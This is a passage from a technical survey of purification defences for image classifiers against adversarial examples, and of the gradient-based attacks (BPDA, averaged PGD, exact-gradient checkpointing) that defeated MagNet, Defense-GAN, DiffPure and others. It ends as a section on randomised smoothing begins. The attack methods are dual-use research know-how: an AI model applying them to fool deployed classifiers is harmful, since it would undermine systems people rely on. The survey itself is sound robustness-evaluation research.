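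To make it harder for an attacker to guess which autoencoder was in use, MagNet trained eight together, with a loss term that rewarded differences between their outputs, and picked one at random as the reformer. An attack on one autoencoder reduced accuracy to about zero when the defence used that autoencoder, but left it above 90% when the defence used another. With a random choice, accuracy was about 81%.

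This figure mostly reflects how often the attacker guesses the right autoencoder. If accuracy is zero in one case out of eight and about 92.5% in the other seven, the average is 81%. Meng and Chen recognised that an attacker who could not predict which autoencoder would be used would have to fool all eight, but they tested only attacks on one at a time. They also removed the detectors for this experiment, because the attack could handle only one network.

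### Carlini and Wagner's reply

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, accepted the restriction that the attacker does not know the defence's weights. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for a single perturbation that would fool all of them. For a chosen wrong class t, they minimised

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ, −κ ) + d · Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0 ).

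Here Z gives the classifier's logits, Rⱼ is the j-th local reformer, and Dⱼ is the j-th local detector, with threshold τⱼ. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second decreases until the logit for class t exceeds every other logit by κ after each reformer is applied. The third reaches zero once every local detector accepts the image. For each image, the attack chose c and d by binary search and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent.

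Carlini and Wagner built some margin into their attack because the defender's autoencoders would differ from theirs. They set κ to 1, so that class t had to score clearly higher than every other class, and made their local detectors reject 1% of normal images, ten times the defender's rate. They tested the resulting images on a MagNet with 16 autoencoders that they had not used in the attack.

The method resembles expectation over transformation, but the randomness comes from training instead of from an image transformation. The sum over local autoencoders estimates the average loss over the autoencoders that a defender might have trained. The method relies on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made against one network to fool another trained for the same task. Optimising against many networks at once makes transfer more likely.

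The same paper covers two other defences, and Carlini and Wagner attacked both with full knowledge of the weights. The distances in the table are averages over the first 1,000 test images, with a random wrong class as the target.

| Defence | Dataset | Success | Mean l2 distance, undefended | Mean l2 distance, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
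| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Training with Gaussian noise | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.66 |
| Training with Gaussian noise | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.56 | 0.66 |

MagNet forced the attacker to use perturbations 37% longer on MNIST and 50% longer on CIFAR-10. These figures probably overstate the defence's strength, because Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of autoencoders, the margin or the thresholds. One limitation is that they had to train their own copies of MagNet and rebuild the CIFAR-10 version from its description, because the published code did not include that version.

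### APE-GAN and training with noise

APE-GAN, which Shiwei Shen and colleagues proposed in 2017, replaces MagNet's autoencoder with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which is trained to tell them from real ones. The generator usually starts from random numbers, but in APE-GAN it starts from an adversarial image and is trained to return one that looks clean. Shen and colleagues used FGSM to make the adversarial images for training.

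Carlini and Wagner broke APE-GAN by replacing the classifier's logits Z(x′) in their usual attack with Z(G(x′)), where G is the generator. The adversarial images were a mean distance of 4.3 from the originals before cleaning and 5.8 after it, and faint lines in them became more pronounced. This is direct evidence that a preprocessor can amplify a perturbation, which Gu and Rigazio's results had only suggested. The exact amount of amplification is uncertain because the two figures are on a different scale from the distances in the table, and Carlini and Wagner do not explain the units.

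The third defence came from Valentina Zantedeschi and colleagues, who trained the classifier on images with added Gaussian noise and capped its activation functions at 1. Noise alone increased the mean distance by 30% on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10. Adding the cap made little difference, changing the increases to 26% and 20%. These gains are similar to those from Gu and Rigazio's contractive penalty. Carlini and Wagner noted that adversarial training increased the distance by significantly more.

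### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, estimated how probable an image is and then searched nearby for a more probable one. They used a PixelCNN, a generative model that goes through an image in a fixed order and predicts each colour value from the earlier ones. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole image:

p(x) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

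One test of whether an image belongs to the training distribution counts the training images that are no more probable than it is. If T of N training images qualify, the p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). With N = 50,000, an input less probable than every training image would have a p-value of about 0.00002. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples from four attacks had systematically lower probabilities than clean images. But random noise of the same maximum size also lowered the probability and did much less harm to accuracy. Low probability alone therefore does not explain the errors, and whether adversarial examples lie off the manifold is a separate dispute.

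The cleaning step looks for the most probable image x* with ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where the defender sets ε somewhat larger than the largest perturbation expected from the attacker. An exact search would take too much computation, so PixelDefend goes through the colour values one at a time and replaces each with the value in the allowed range to which the PixelCNN assigns the highest probability, given the values already cleaned. *PixelDefend* reports that this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack tested from 32% to 70%. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that PixelDefend uses one model for both of the jobs that MagNet splits between its detector and reformer.

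Song and colleagues did not expect end-to-end attacks to be practical, because cleaning a CIFAR-10 image takes thousands of dependent steps, each with its own network evaluation, and gradients tend to vanish over such a long chain. Athalye and colleagues avoided backpropagating through these steps with BPDA, which ran PixelDefend on the forward pass but replaced it with the identity function on the backward pass. At an l-infinity budget of 0.031, this reduced the accuracy of an ordinary classifier protected by PixelDefend to 9%, whereas *PixelDefend* had claimed 46% for this setting. Using the identity function on the forward pass as well did not work at all, because the attack was then optimised against the classifier without PixelDefend.

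Athalye and colleagues also placed PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier, but the combination was no more robust than the classifier alone.

### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used an ordinary GAN generator, which turns a short vector z of random numbers into an image G(z). The set of all images it can produce is a surface of low dimension and serves as an explicit model of the data manifold. To classify an input x, Defense-GAN searches for the z that minimises

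‖G(z) − x‖₂²

and passes G(z) to the classifier. The main experiments used 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points. The number of steps involves a trade-off, because more steps reproduce clean images more accurately but can also reproduce some of the adversarial noise.

On MNIST, Samangouei and colleagues' defence kept accuracy between 91.6% and 98.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, depending on the classifier, while MagNet kept less than 4%. They attributed the resistance to their defence's search loop, because an attacker has to backpropagate through every step.

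Their own results contain signs of gradient masking. They used FGSM with a budget of 0.3 to attack one classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The classifier kept 87.9% accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge, but only 58.6% or 47.9% against attackers who used a substitute network. Samangouei and colleagues also remarked that perturbations of this size make the images hard even for people to classify, so 87.9% is implausibly high for a strong attack. Athalye and colleagues also noticed that the Carlini–Wagner attack caused errors on at most about 30% of images, even with no limit on the size of its perturbations.

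Athalye and colleagues made two attacks on Defense-GAN. The first assumed a perfect search that always finds the closest image the generator can produce. Such a search would return any image G(z) unchanged, so the attacker needs an adversarial example on the generator's own surface. They found these by minimising

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

over z, where ℓ is a loss that rewards misclassification. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it does not vanish. The attack succeeded on every image. Its mean l2 distance was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier, so even perfect projection would have raised the attacker's cost by less than half.

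These images often failed against the real Defense-GAN, because its imperfect search moved them to other points on the surface. The second attack applied BPDA to the actual search and reduced accuracy to 55%, with l2 distances of up to about 4.0, more than two fifths of the l2 norm of a typical MNIST image. Athalye and colleagues had therefore completely broken the principle behind Defense-GAN, but only partly broken its implementation. The 55% was measured against only one attack, and it depends on search errors that a better generator or optimiser might remove.

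### The guided denoiser

Gu and Rigazio had blamed their failure partly on an autoencoder that learned to reproduce pixels without regard to the classification task. In December 2017, Fangzhou Liao and colleagues addressed this with the high-level representation guided denoiser, which they trained to make the classifier's internal representation of a denoised adversarial image similar to that of the clean image. It also worked on ImageNet photographs, which are much harder to model than MNIST digits.

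Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke the denoiser by running PGD on it and the classifier together. Ordinary PGD was enough because the denoiser is differentiable and uses no randomness. At 4/255, a smaller budget than the original work had considered, accuracy fell to 0%. The attack could also make the system output a randomly chosen wrong class, with a 100% success rate.

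The same paper examines Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the result. The replacement step has no usable derivative, so Athalye and Carlini applied BPDA. Accuracy again fell to 0%. They counted a targeted attack as successful only if the randomised defence gave the target class at least nine times out of ten, and the attacks still succeeded on 97% of images.

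Training the denoiser on the classifier's representations therefore did not solve the problem from 2014. The denoiser learned to correct one set of adversarial images, but PGD found others that it could not correct.

### Denoising inside the network

In *Fortified Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) moved the denoiser into the classifier's hidden layers. They argued that the data manifold becomes flatter in deeper layers, which should make it easier to detect points off the manifold and move them back. A fortified network adds Gaussian noise n to a hidden layer's output h and passes D(E(h + n)) to the next layer, where E and D are the encoder and decoder of a small autoencoder.

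The classifier and autoencoders train together on clean and adversarial images. One loss term trains each autoencoder to recover h from its noisy version. Another trains it to map the hidden values of an adversarial image to those of the clean image. With this second term, the autoencoder can also learn to correct perturbations that stay on the manifold, because the target is the original image's representation rather than the nearest plausible one.

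Lamb and colleagues found some evidence in favour of working in the hidden layers. As they made the autoencoders smaller, reconstruction error in the hidden layers continued to distinguish adversarial images from clean ones, but the difference quickly disappeared in the input space. The gains in accuracy were small.

| Dataset and attack | Adversarial training | Fortified network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD at 0.1 | 96.98% | 98.09% |
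| Fashion-MNIST, PGD at 0.1 | 77.90% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM at 0.03 | 79.34% | 81.80% |

On MNIST with FGSM at 0.3, the fortified network reached 97.97% accuracy, compared with 96.36% for adversarial training. Without the adversarial loss term, it reached only 96.46%, so denoising random noise contributed almost nothing. Lamb and colleagues also found that switching the activation function to leaky ReLU raised plain adversarial training to 99.2%, above the fortified network's result. They concluded that their own baselines and earlier published ones had been too weak.

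The CIFAR-10 result is the least informative, because both training and testing used FGSM, and networks trained on one-step attacks can fail completely against multi-step ones. Lamb and colleagues checked for gradient masking on Fashion-MNIST and found that PGD succeeded once they allowed large enough perturbations. They acknowledged that their method had improved robustness only when combined with adversarial training. All these figures come from their own tests, and Fortified Networks was not among the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined.

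### Attackers who ignore the defence

Cleaning the input often works against an attacker who targets the classifier alone, as it did for Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder and in MagNet's published results. Defense-GAN also gave some protection against attacks that used a substitute network. When these attacks used FGSM with ε = 0.3 on MNIST, accuracy was between 88% and 94% with Defense-GAN, compared with 21% to 81% without it.

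Liao and colleagues had tested their denoiser only against attackers unaware of the defence, whom they called "oblivious", borrowing the term from Carlini and Wagner. Athalye and Carlini replied that such attackers are extremely weak, and useful only for showing that some defences fail even against them. A serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present and try to get around it. Even an attacker who cannot see a system's weights may know what kind of defence it uses.

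MagNet's protection also turned out to depend on which attack the oblivious attacker chose. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, computed perturbations against the bare classifier with EAD, an extension of the Carlini–Wagner attack that minimises

c · f(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂² + β‖x′ − x‖₁,

where f rewards misclassification. The last term favours perturbations that change few pixels. After each gradient step, the attack cancels any pixel change of at most β and shrinks the others by β.

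About 90% of the EAD examples got past MagNet on MNIST and about 80% on CIFAR-10. The original Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded at most 10% of the time on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10. Even the 52% is far worse for MagNet than Meng and Chen's results, which Lu and colleagues could not reproduce with the copies of MagNet they trained themselves.

It is less clear why EAD did so much better. Lu and colleagues attributed it to EAD concentrating its perturbations on the important pixels, but the perturbations may also have been larger. The reported sizes don't settle this, because for one MNIST setting the mean l1 length (0.43) is smaller than the mean l2 length (2.80), which is mathematically impossible. They also tried stronger versions of MagNet, with additional detectors and 256 filters per layer instead of three, and EAD still evaded them.

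## Purification with diffusion models

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN were limited by how well the generative models of 2017 and 2018 captured natural images. Diffusion models later overtook both PixelCNNs and GANs at generating images, and in 2022 Weili Nie and colleagues used one to build a purifier called DiffPure. They placed it in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier that had never trained on adversarial examples, and reported 70.64% robust accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Later tests of DiffPure and close relatives at the same budget gave much lower figures, between 17% and 47%.

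### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns images into noise. DiffPure applies the early part of that process to the input and then reverses it. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) describes the procedure, which has three steps in its discrete form.

1. Choose a time t* and add all the noise at once, giving √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε. Here ε is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 per value, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows.
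2. Remove the noise gradually. At each time t, a network n estimates the noise in the current image xₜ, and the purifier computes xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ · n(xₜ, t) / √(1 − aₜ)) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜzₜ.
3. Give the final image x₀ to the classifier.

In the second step, βₜ is the variance of the noise that the forward process adds at time t, and aₜ is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to that time. The last term adds a little fresh noise zₜ, so the purifier uses random numbers in both the forward and reverse processes.

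The noise estimate is approximately the score of the noisy data multiplied by −√(1 − aₜ). Each reverse step therefore moves the image towards more probable inputs, as the ideal denoising autoencoder does, but it uses a network trained for every noise level.

For l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, t* is 100 of the model's 1,000 time steps. With the usual noise schedule, this shrinks pixel values by about 5% and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, while the attacker may change each value by at most eight. Nie and colleagues proved that the noisy versions of clean and adversarial images become harder to tell apart as t* grows, but too much noise destroys the image's content. Lee and Kim varied t* from 30 to 300 and found that clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose until about 200 and then fell.

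### Getting gradients through the purifier

An end-to-end attack must differentiate through all 100 denoising steps. Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's intermediate values at every step, and Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB of graphics memory. The attack is also slow. PGD with 200 iterations, averaging over 20 random draws at each iteration, runs the purifier 4,000 times per image. At 100 denoising steps per run, that is 400,000 network evaluations, not counting the backward passes.

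Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to save memory when computing gradients through DiffPure. DiffPure uses a continuous-time diffusion model, whose reverse process is a differential equation with random noise. The adjoint method solves a second equation that recovers the earlier states and computes the gradient, so the states don't have to be stored. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of the numerical solver.

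Lee and Kim instead attacked a surrogate. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they ran the attack through a 20-step chain and tested the resulting images on the full 100-step chain. Ordinary backpropagation is feasible through the shorter chain, but the gradients only approximate those of the full chain.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients with checkpointing, an established technique for training deep networks.

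1. Run the purifier forwards, saving only the image xₜ and the random noise zₜ at each step.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the final image.
3. Go back one step, rerun that step from its saved image and noise, and use the chain rule to pass the gradient through it.
4. Discard the intermediate values and repeat until the gradient reaches the original input.

Saving the noise ensures that each rerun reproduces the original step. Graphics memory holds only one step's intermediate values at a time. The number of saved images still grows with the number of steps, but 100 CIFAR-10 images take up only about a megabyte. In a test on another purifier, checkpointing doubled the running time, while ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps.

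### From 70.64% to 42.75%

Nie and colleagues obtained their 70.64% accuracy with AutoAttack and adjoint gradients on 512 test images. Lee and Kim also used 512 images, but attacked with 200 steps of PGD and 20 random draws per step. DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy when PGD used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used the surrogate gradients. The change of gradients therefore accounts for the whole decline from 70.64% to 46.84%, since PGD with adjoint gradients was weaker than the original AutoAttack.

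AutoAttack with surrogate gradients left 63.60% accuracy, so the standard benchmark attack was also a poor choice for this defence. The surrogate's step size mattered too, and PGD left 62.93% accuracy when Lee and Kim made the steps five times as large.

The new figure put DiffPure behind adversarial training, which it had previously beaten. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture as DiffPure's classifier kept 66.01% accuracy under PGD. Other purifiers lost even more accuracy than DiffPure. GDMP, a diffusion purifier that pulls the image back towards the input during denoising to preserve its content, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. Without the pull, it kept 38.44%. The pull probably preserves some of the adversarial perturbation, because the input contains it.

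Du and colleagues tested DiffPure on 510 images with AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD. The attack took 100 steps with exact gradients, again averaged over 20 draws. Robust accuracy was 42.75% when they purified each adversarial image 50 times and averaged the classifier's outputs, and 45.69% when they scored a single purification.

The difference between 46.84% and 42.75% could easily arise from the choice of images, because a sample of about 500 has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. But on the same 510 images, accuracy was 50.59% under the surrogate attack and 41.76% under ordinary PGD with exact gradients, so the exact gradients made the attack stronger. They also reduced accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, where a purified ResNet-50 kept 22% on a sample of 100 images, compared with the 40.93% that Nie and colleagues had reported.

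The way researchers score a randomised defence can change its measured accuracy more than the choice of attack does. DiffAttack, which Mintong Kang, Dawn Song and Bo Li published in 2023, also recomputes parts of the diffusion chain to save memory, and adds a loss that pushes the intermediate images away from their normal course. The published accuracy for DiffPure under this attack was 46.88%, but when Du and colleagues purified the adversarial images 50 times each, accuracy was 61.57%. An attack that stops at the first wrong answer can keep an image that the defence would classify correctly on most other purification runs.

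Du and colleagues also repeated one attack three times on the same 60 images. Accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one purification per image, and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50.

### Energy-based purifiers

Energy-based purifiers use a different generative model but have the same problem with long random chains. The model is a network U that assigns each image an energy, with probability proportional to exp(−U(x)). The purifier repeats

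xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (η²/2)∇U(xₖ) + ηzₖ,

where η is the step size and zₖ is random noise. Each step moves the image towards lower energy and adds a small random change. In 2021 Mitch Hill, Jonathan Mitchell and Song-Chun Zhu proposed a defence that takes 1,500 such steps. They reported 54.90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA, with the identity function on the backward pass.

Each purification step contains the gradient of U, so an end-to-end attack needs second derivatives. The Jacobian of one step is the identity minus η²/2 times the Hessian of U. The original network used leaky ReLUs, which make U piecewise linear, so the Hessian is zero almost everywhere and the exact Jacobian is the identity. An exact-gradient attack is therefore no better than BPDA. The same missing second derivative made gradient penalties hard to train in ReLU networks.

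Du and colleagues trained a version of the network with a smooth activation function. It kept 49.80% accuracy under BPDA but only 6.08% under PGD with exact gradients, which is strong evidence against the smooth version's robustness. The result is also evidence against the original network's robustness, because its 54.90% accuracy was likewise measured with an attack whose gradients ignored the purifier. That evidence is indirect, since the 6.08% was measured on a different trained model.

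### Fixing the random draws

All these attacks on diffusion purifiers average over the random draws because the attacker cannot know which ones the defence will use. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker that knowledge. Once the draws are fixed, the purifier is deterministic, so PGD can attack the exact function that will process the image.

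They compared two diffusion purifiers, both with smaller networks than DiffPure's. One used DDPM, the standard discrete-time procedure, which adds noise in both the forward and the reverse process. The other used DDIM, a variant with a deterministic reverse process. When the attacker knew only the forward noise, the DDIM purifier lost almost all its robustness, but the DDPM purifier kept much of it. The DDPM purifier lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew the reverse noise too. These results count against the explanation that the initial noise simply washes out the perturbation, because knowing that noise should then have affected both purifiers similarly.

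Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, quote a robust accuracy of 16.8% from these tests with known draws. Liu and colleagues' DDPM purifier had kept 47.27% accuracy under ordinary 20-step PGD that averaged over ten draws. Yuezhang and Wei ran a similar test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a DDPM purifier and 40-step PGD. Accuracy was 71.9% when PGD used one draw per step, 59.3% when it averaged over 15 draws, and 23.7% when the draws were fixed and known.

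| Year | Purifier | Gradients or knowledge available to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | DiffPure | Adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| 2023 | DiffPure | Gradients from a shorter chain | 46.84% |
| 2026 | DiffPure | Exact gradients | 42.75% |
| 2024 | Smaller diffusion model | Random draws known | 16.8% |
| 2025 | DDPM | Exact gradients, random draws known | 23.7% |

The last two rows change both the purifier and the attacker's knowledge, so the drop from 42.75% to 16.8% does not measure the effect of randomness in DiffPure itself.

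Liu and colleagues defend the test as a way to separate what the purifier removes from what its randomness hides. They add that it can be realistic, because an attacker might learn the seed or state of the computer's pseudo-random number generator. Yuezhang and Wei argue that an ordinary attack on a random purifier is a transfer attack, since it computes a perturbation for one set of draws and tests it on another. They found that perturbations for two fixed sets of draws had an average agreement of 0.08, where 1 means the same direction. Averaging gradients over many draws raised the agreement with the best direction for a given set to only 0.17.

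A defender can draw fresh random numbers from a secure source after the attacker has submitted the image. Under the rule from Carlini and colleagues, the attacker knows the distribution of these numbers but not their values, so an image that fools the system for one set of draws but not for most others is a weak adversarial example. Du and colleagues accordingly define the defended classifier as the average over all possible draws and estimate that average from 50 draws.

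The low agreement also does not prove that averaging is a poor attack. Suppose the best directions for different draws share one common component and are otherwise unrelated. An average agreement of 0.08 between pairs then means that each direction has an agreement of √0.08, about 0.28, with the common component. Even a perfect average over infinitely many draws would have an agreement of only 0.28 with the best direction for each draw. An attacker who must commit to an image in advance can do little about the remaining mismatch, so randomness does provide some real protection against that attacker.

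The protection this gives in practice depends on how the defender uses the randomness. Suppose an adversarial image fools 30% of draws. If the system makes one draw per submission and the attacker can submit the image ten times, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the system takes a majority vote over 50 draws, the chance of a wrong majority is about one in a thousand. Robust accuracy with fresh draws is the relevant figure if the system votes, keeps its random numbers secret and limits repeated attempts. Accuracy with fixed draws shows how much the denoising itself contributes.

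### How the purifier compresses small differences

Yuezhang and Wei found that purification left adversarial images farther from the clean images than before, although Nie and colleagues had described it as recovering the clean image. For CIFAR-10 images under PGD, the average l2 distance was 1.08 before purification, about 9 after the noise was added and 3.64 at the end. The largest change to any single value grew from 0.031 to 0.316. A measure of visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796, so the images also looked less like the originals. APE-GAN had likewise left images farther from the originals after cleaning.

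Purification also moved images with small random changes further from the originals, so the growth in distance is not specific to attacks. It brought images closer to the originals only when the starting noise was much larger. Images with random noise that started at a distance of 4.0 ended at 3.8, and those that started at 8.0 ended at 5.3.

Yuezhang and Wei studied a small neighbourhood of each clean image to explain how a purifier can protect a classifier while moving images away from the originals. They used random noise to sample points at an average distance of 1.00 from their centre, then purified them. The outputs spread out to an average distance of 3.28 when the purifier used fresh random draws for each point, but clustered within 0.24 of their centre when it used the same draws for every point.

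For fixed draws ξ, we can write the purifier near a clean image x as

f_ξ(x + δ) ≈ f_ξ(x) + Jδ,

where J is the purifier's Jacobian at x. The first term is the purified clean image. It may lie well away from x, but this does little harm if the classifier still recognises it. The second term is what remains of the perturbation, and the purifier protects the classifier by making this term small. Changing the draws moves the first term by much more than the attacker's perturbation does, which explains why the outputs spread out when the draws vary.

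Yuezhang and Wei define the compression rate as ‖f_ξ(x + δ) − f_ξ(x)‖/‖δ‖, averaged over small random perturbations δ. A lower rate means stronger compression. As t* grew, the DDPM purifier's compression rate fell and its robust accuracy with fixed draws rose.

| t* | Compression rate | Robust accuracy, fixed draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.420 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
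| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

At t* = 100, the purifier reduces a typical change of eight brightness steps to the equivalent of about 1.8. Robust accuracy then depends on how many images the bare classifier still classifies correctly after a change of that size. Yuezhang and Wei measured the smallest successful perturbation at each purified image and used the compression rate to predict robust accuracy. The predicted and measured values were 26.0% and 23.7% for the DDPM purifier, 10.6% and 10.9% for DDIM, and 40.9% and 34.9% for a version without the forward noise. The predictions rank the three methods correctly, but they rely on random perturbations. An attacker can look for directions that the purifier compresses less, which may explain why two of the predictions were too high.

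The compression mostly affects off-manifold directions, for the same reason as in a denoising autoencoder. If the data are Gaussian with standard deviation s in some direction, a purifier step of size h along the score multiplies an offset in that direction by 1 − h/s². With h = 0.00001, the factor is 0.9 for a normal direction with s = 0.01 and 0.99999 for a tangent direction with s = 1. After 20 steps, the purifier has removed 88% of the normal offset and almost none of the tangent offset.

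Yuezhang and Wei found a similar pattern in the real diffusion model. They measured how much each step of the reverse process compressed a random perturbation. The compression was strong at first and then weakened, as expected if the purifier removed the off-manifold part and left the on-manifold part. This evidence is indirect, because they defined the on-manifold directions as those in which the model's own score changes slowly and did not compare these directions with an independent estimate of the image manifold.

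Randomness in the purifier protects the classifier for a separate reason. Yuezhang and Wei tested an undefended classifier by rotating perturbations from random directions towards the adversarial direction without changing their length. For most images, the prediction stayed correct until the perturbation was close enough to the adversarial direction, then changed abruptly. They concluded that the harmful directions around an image form a cap around one main direction. Changing the purifier's random draws moves this cap, so a perturbation aimed at the old cap often misses the new one.

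Yuezhang and Wei attribute to randomness the 35.6-point difference between the 59.3% under averaging and the 23.7% for known draws. This difference depends on the attack as well as the defence, and a stronger averaging attack would reduce it. Their attacks with unknown draws all had an agreement of about 0.2 or less with the best direction, so they tested none between that level and perfect agreement.

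The compression itself gives real protection, since an undefended classifier of the same kind has no robust accuracy at 8/255. On 200 ImageNet images at 4/255, Yuezhang and Wei measured 29.5% accuracy with fixed draws. That figure is less reliable because they only had the resources to run BPDA there, and attacks using exact gradients had proved much stronger against purifiers on CIFAR-10.

### Attacks outside the norm ball

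A purifier's training does not depend on a particular attack budget, so its designers could hope that it would also remove other kinds of perturbation. DiffBreak, a toolkit by Andre Kassis, Urs Hengartner and Yaoliang Yu, includes an attack that changes an image's low frequencies, meaning its gradual variations across large areas. The attack is not limited to a small l-infinity ball, so robust accuracy at 8/255 does not show how well a purifier withstands it.

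Denoising theory suggests why low frequencies could be a weak point. An ideal denoiser keeps a fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of an offset, where s is the spread of natural images in the direction of the offset and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. DiffPure's σ is about 0.16 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. At that noise level, the denoiser keeps less than 2% of the offset if s is 0.02, but about 98% if s is 1. Natural images vary far more in their low frequencies than in their fine detail, so a gradual change in brightness or colour looks like part of an ordinary picture, and the denoiser may remove little of it.

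### Attempts to strengthen purifiers

Lee and Kim purified each image in eight successive rounds, adding little noise in the first rounds and more in the last, and averaged ten runs. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.84% to 55.82%, which is still below adversarial training. The 55.82% may be too high, because the strongest attack they found used gradients from a shorter chain, with only three rounds and a total of seven denoising steps.

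Placing a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier lowered its robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24% with t* = 100, and to 52.97% with t* = 200. Nie and colleagues had reported a benefit from this combination, but they had used adjoint gradients.

Liu and colleagues instead trained the diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations. Their method repeatedly searches for a perturbation that makes a fixed classifier misclassify the denoised image, then trains the diffusion model to remove it. Because diffusion models are designed to remove Gaussian noise, the method first replaces the perturbation's values with Gaussian ones, keeping their ranking from smallest to largest. They report that this improved robustness across several diffusion purifiers and datasets. The approach resembles Gu and Rigazio's first autoencoder, but it generates new perturbations against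 the purifier and classifier together during training.

Yuezhang and Wei propose designing purifiers directly for compression. Such a purifier should keep clean images recognisable while shrinking the neighbourhood around each purified image as much as possible, without relying on randomness. In their measurements, these goals can conflict. Raising t* strengthens the compression, but if t* is too high, the classifier fails to recognise many purified clean images. A compression rate measured with small random noise also does not guarantee protection against large, gradual changes such as DiffBreak's.

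### Purifiers on unfamiliar datasets

A purifier moves images towards its training data, so it may fail on images from a different source. Du and colleagues tested this by placing two purifiers trained on other datasets in front of their CIFAR-10 classifier, which had 95.10% clean accuracy on its own. One was trained on FOOD, a dataset of food photographs, and the other on CINIC10, which combines CIFAR-10 with images from ImageNet. The accuracies below come from averaging 50 purifications, with attacks at 8/255.

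| Purifier's training data | Clean | BPDA | PGD with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| CINIC10 | 90.43% | 43.33% | 37.89% |
| FOOD | 82.75% | 36.86% | 7.65% |

The FOOD purifier left most clean images recognisable but gave little protection against the stronger attack. A purifier can therefore lose most of its robustness on unfamiliar images and still seem to work, judging by clean accuracy. The FOOD and CINIC10 purifiers also looked much closer in robustness under BPDA than under exact gradients.

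Du and colleagues see some potential for purifiers trained on diverse data, because the CINIC10 purifier did 2.4 points better under PGD than the one trained on CIFAR-10. That difference is small for 510 images, and CINIC10 contains CIFAR-10, so the purifier was not working on unfamiliar images. FOOD is the only real test of unfamiliar data here, and there the protection mostly disappeared.

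## Denoisers inside randomised smoothing

The robust accuracies reported for purifiers are upper bounds, and they fell as attacks improved. Randomised smoothing provides a lower bound. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. A theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain l2 length can change the result, even if the attacker knows everything about the system.

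### The smoothed classifier

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the input:

g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + ε) = c),

where ε is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every input value. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues, and later Bai Li and colleagues, had already proved guarantees for such classifiers, but their radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the class probabilities alone can support. If f returns the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B, then g gives the same answer for all perturbations with an l2 length below

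R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. The probabilities of the other classes add up to at most 1 − p_A, so it is always safe to set p_B = 1 − p_A. The certified radius then simplifies to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. On a CIFAR-10 image with values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of this length could change a single value by 163 brightness steps or all 3,072 values by about 2.9 steps each.

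### Why the guarantee holds

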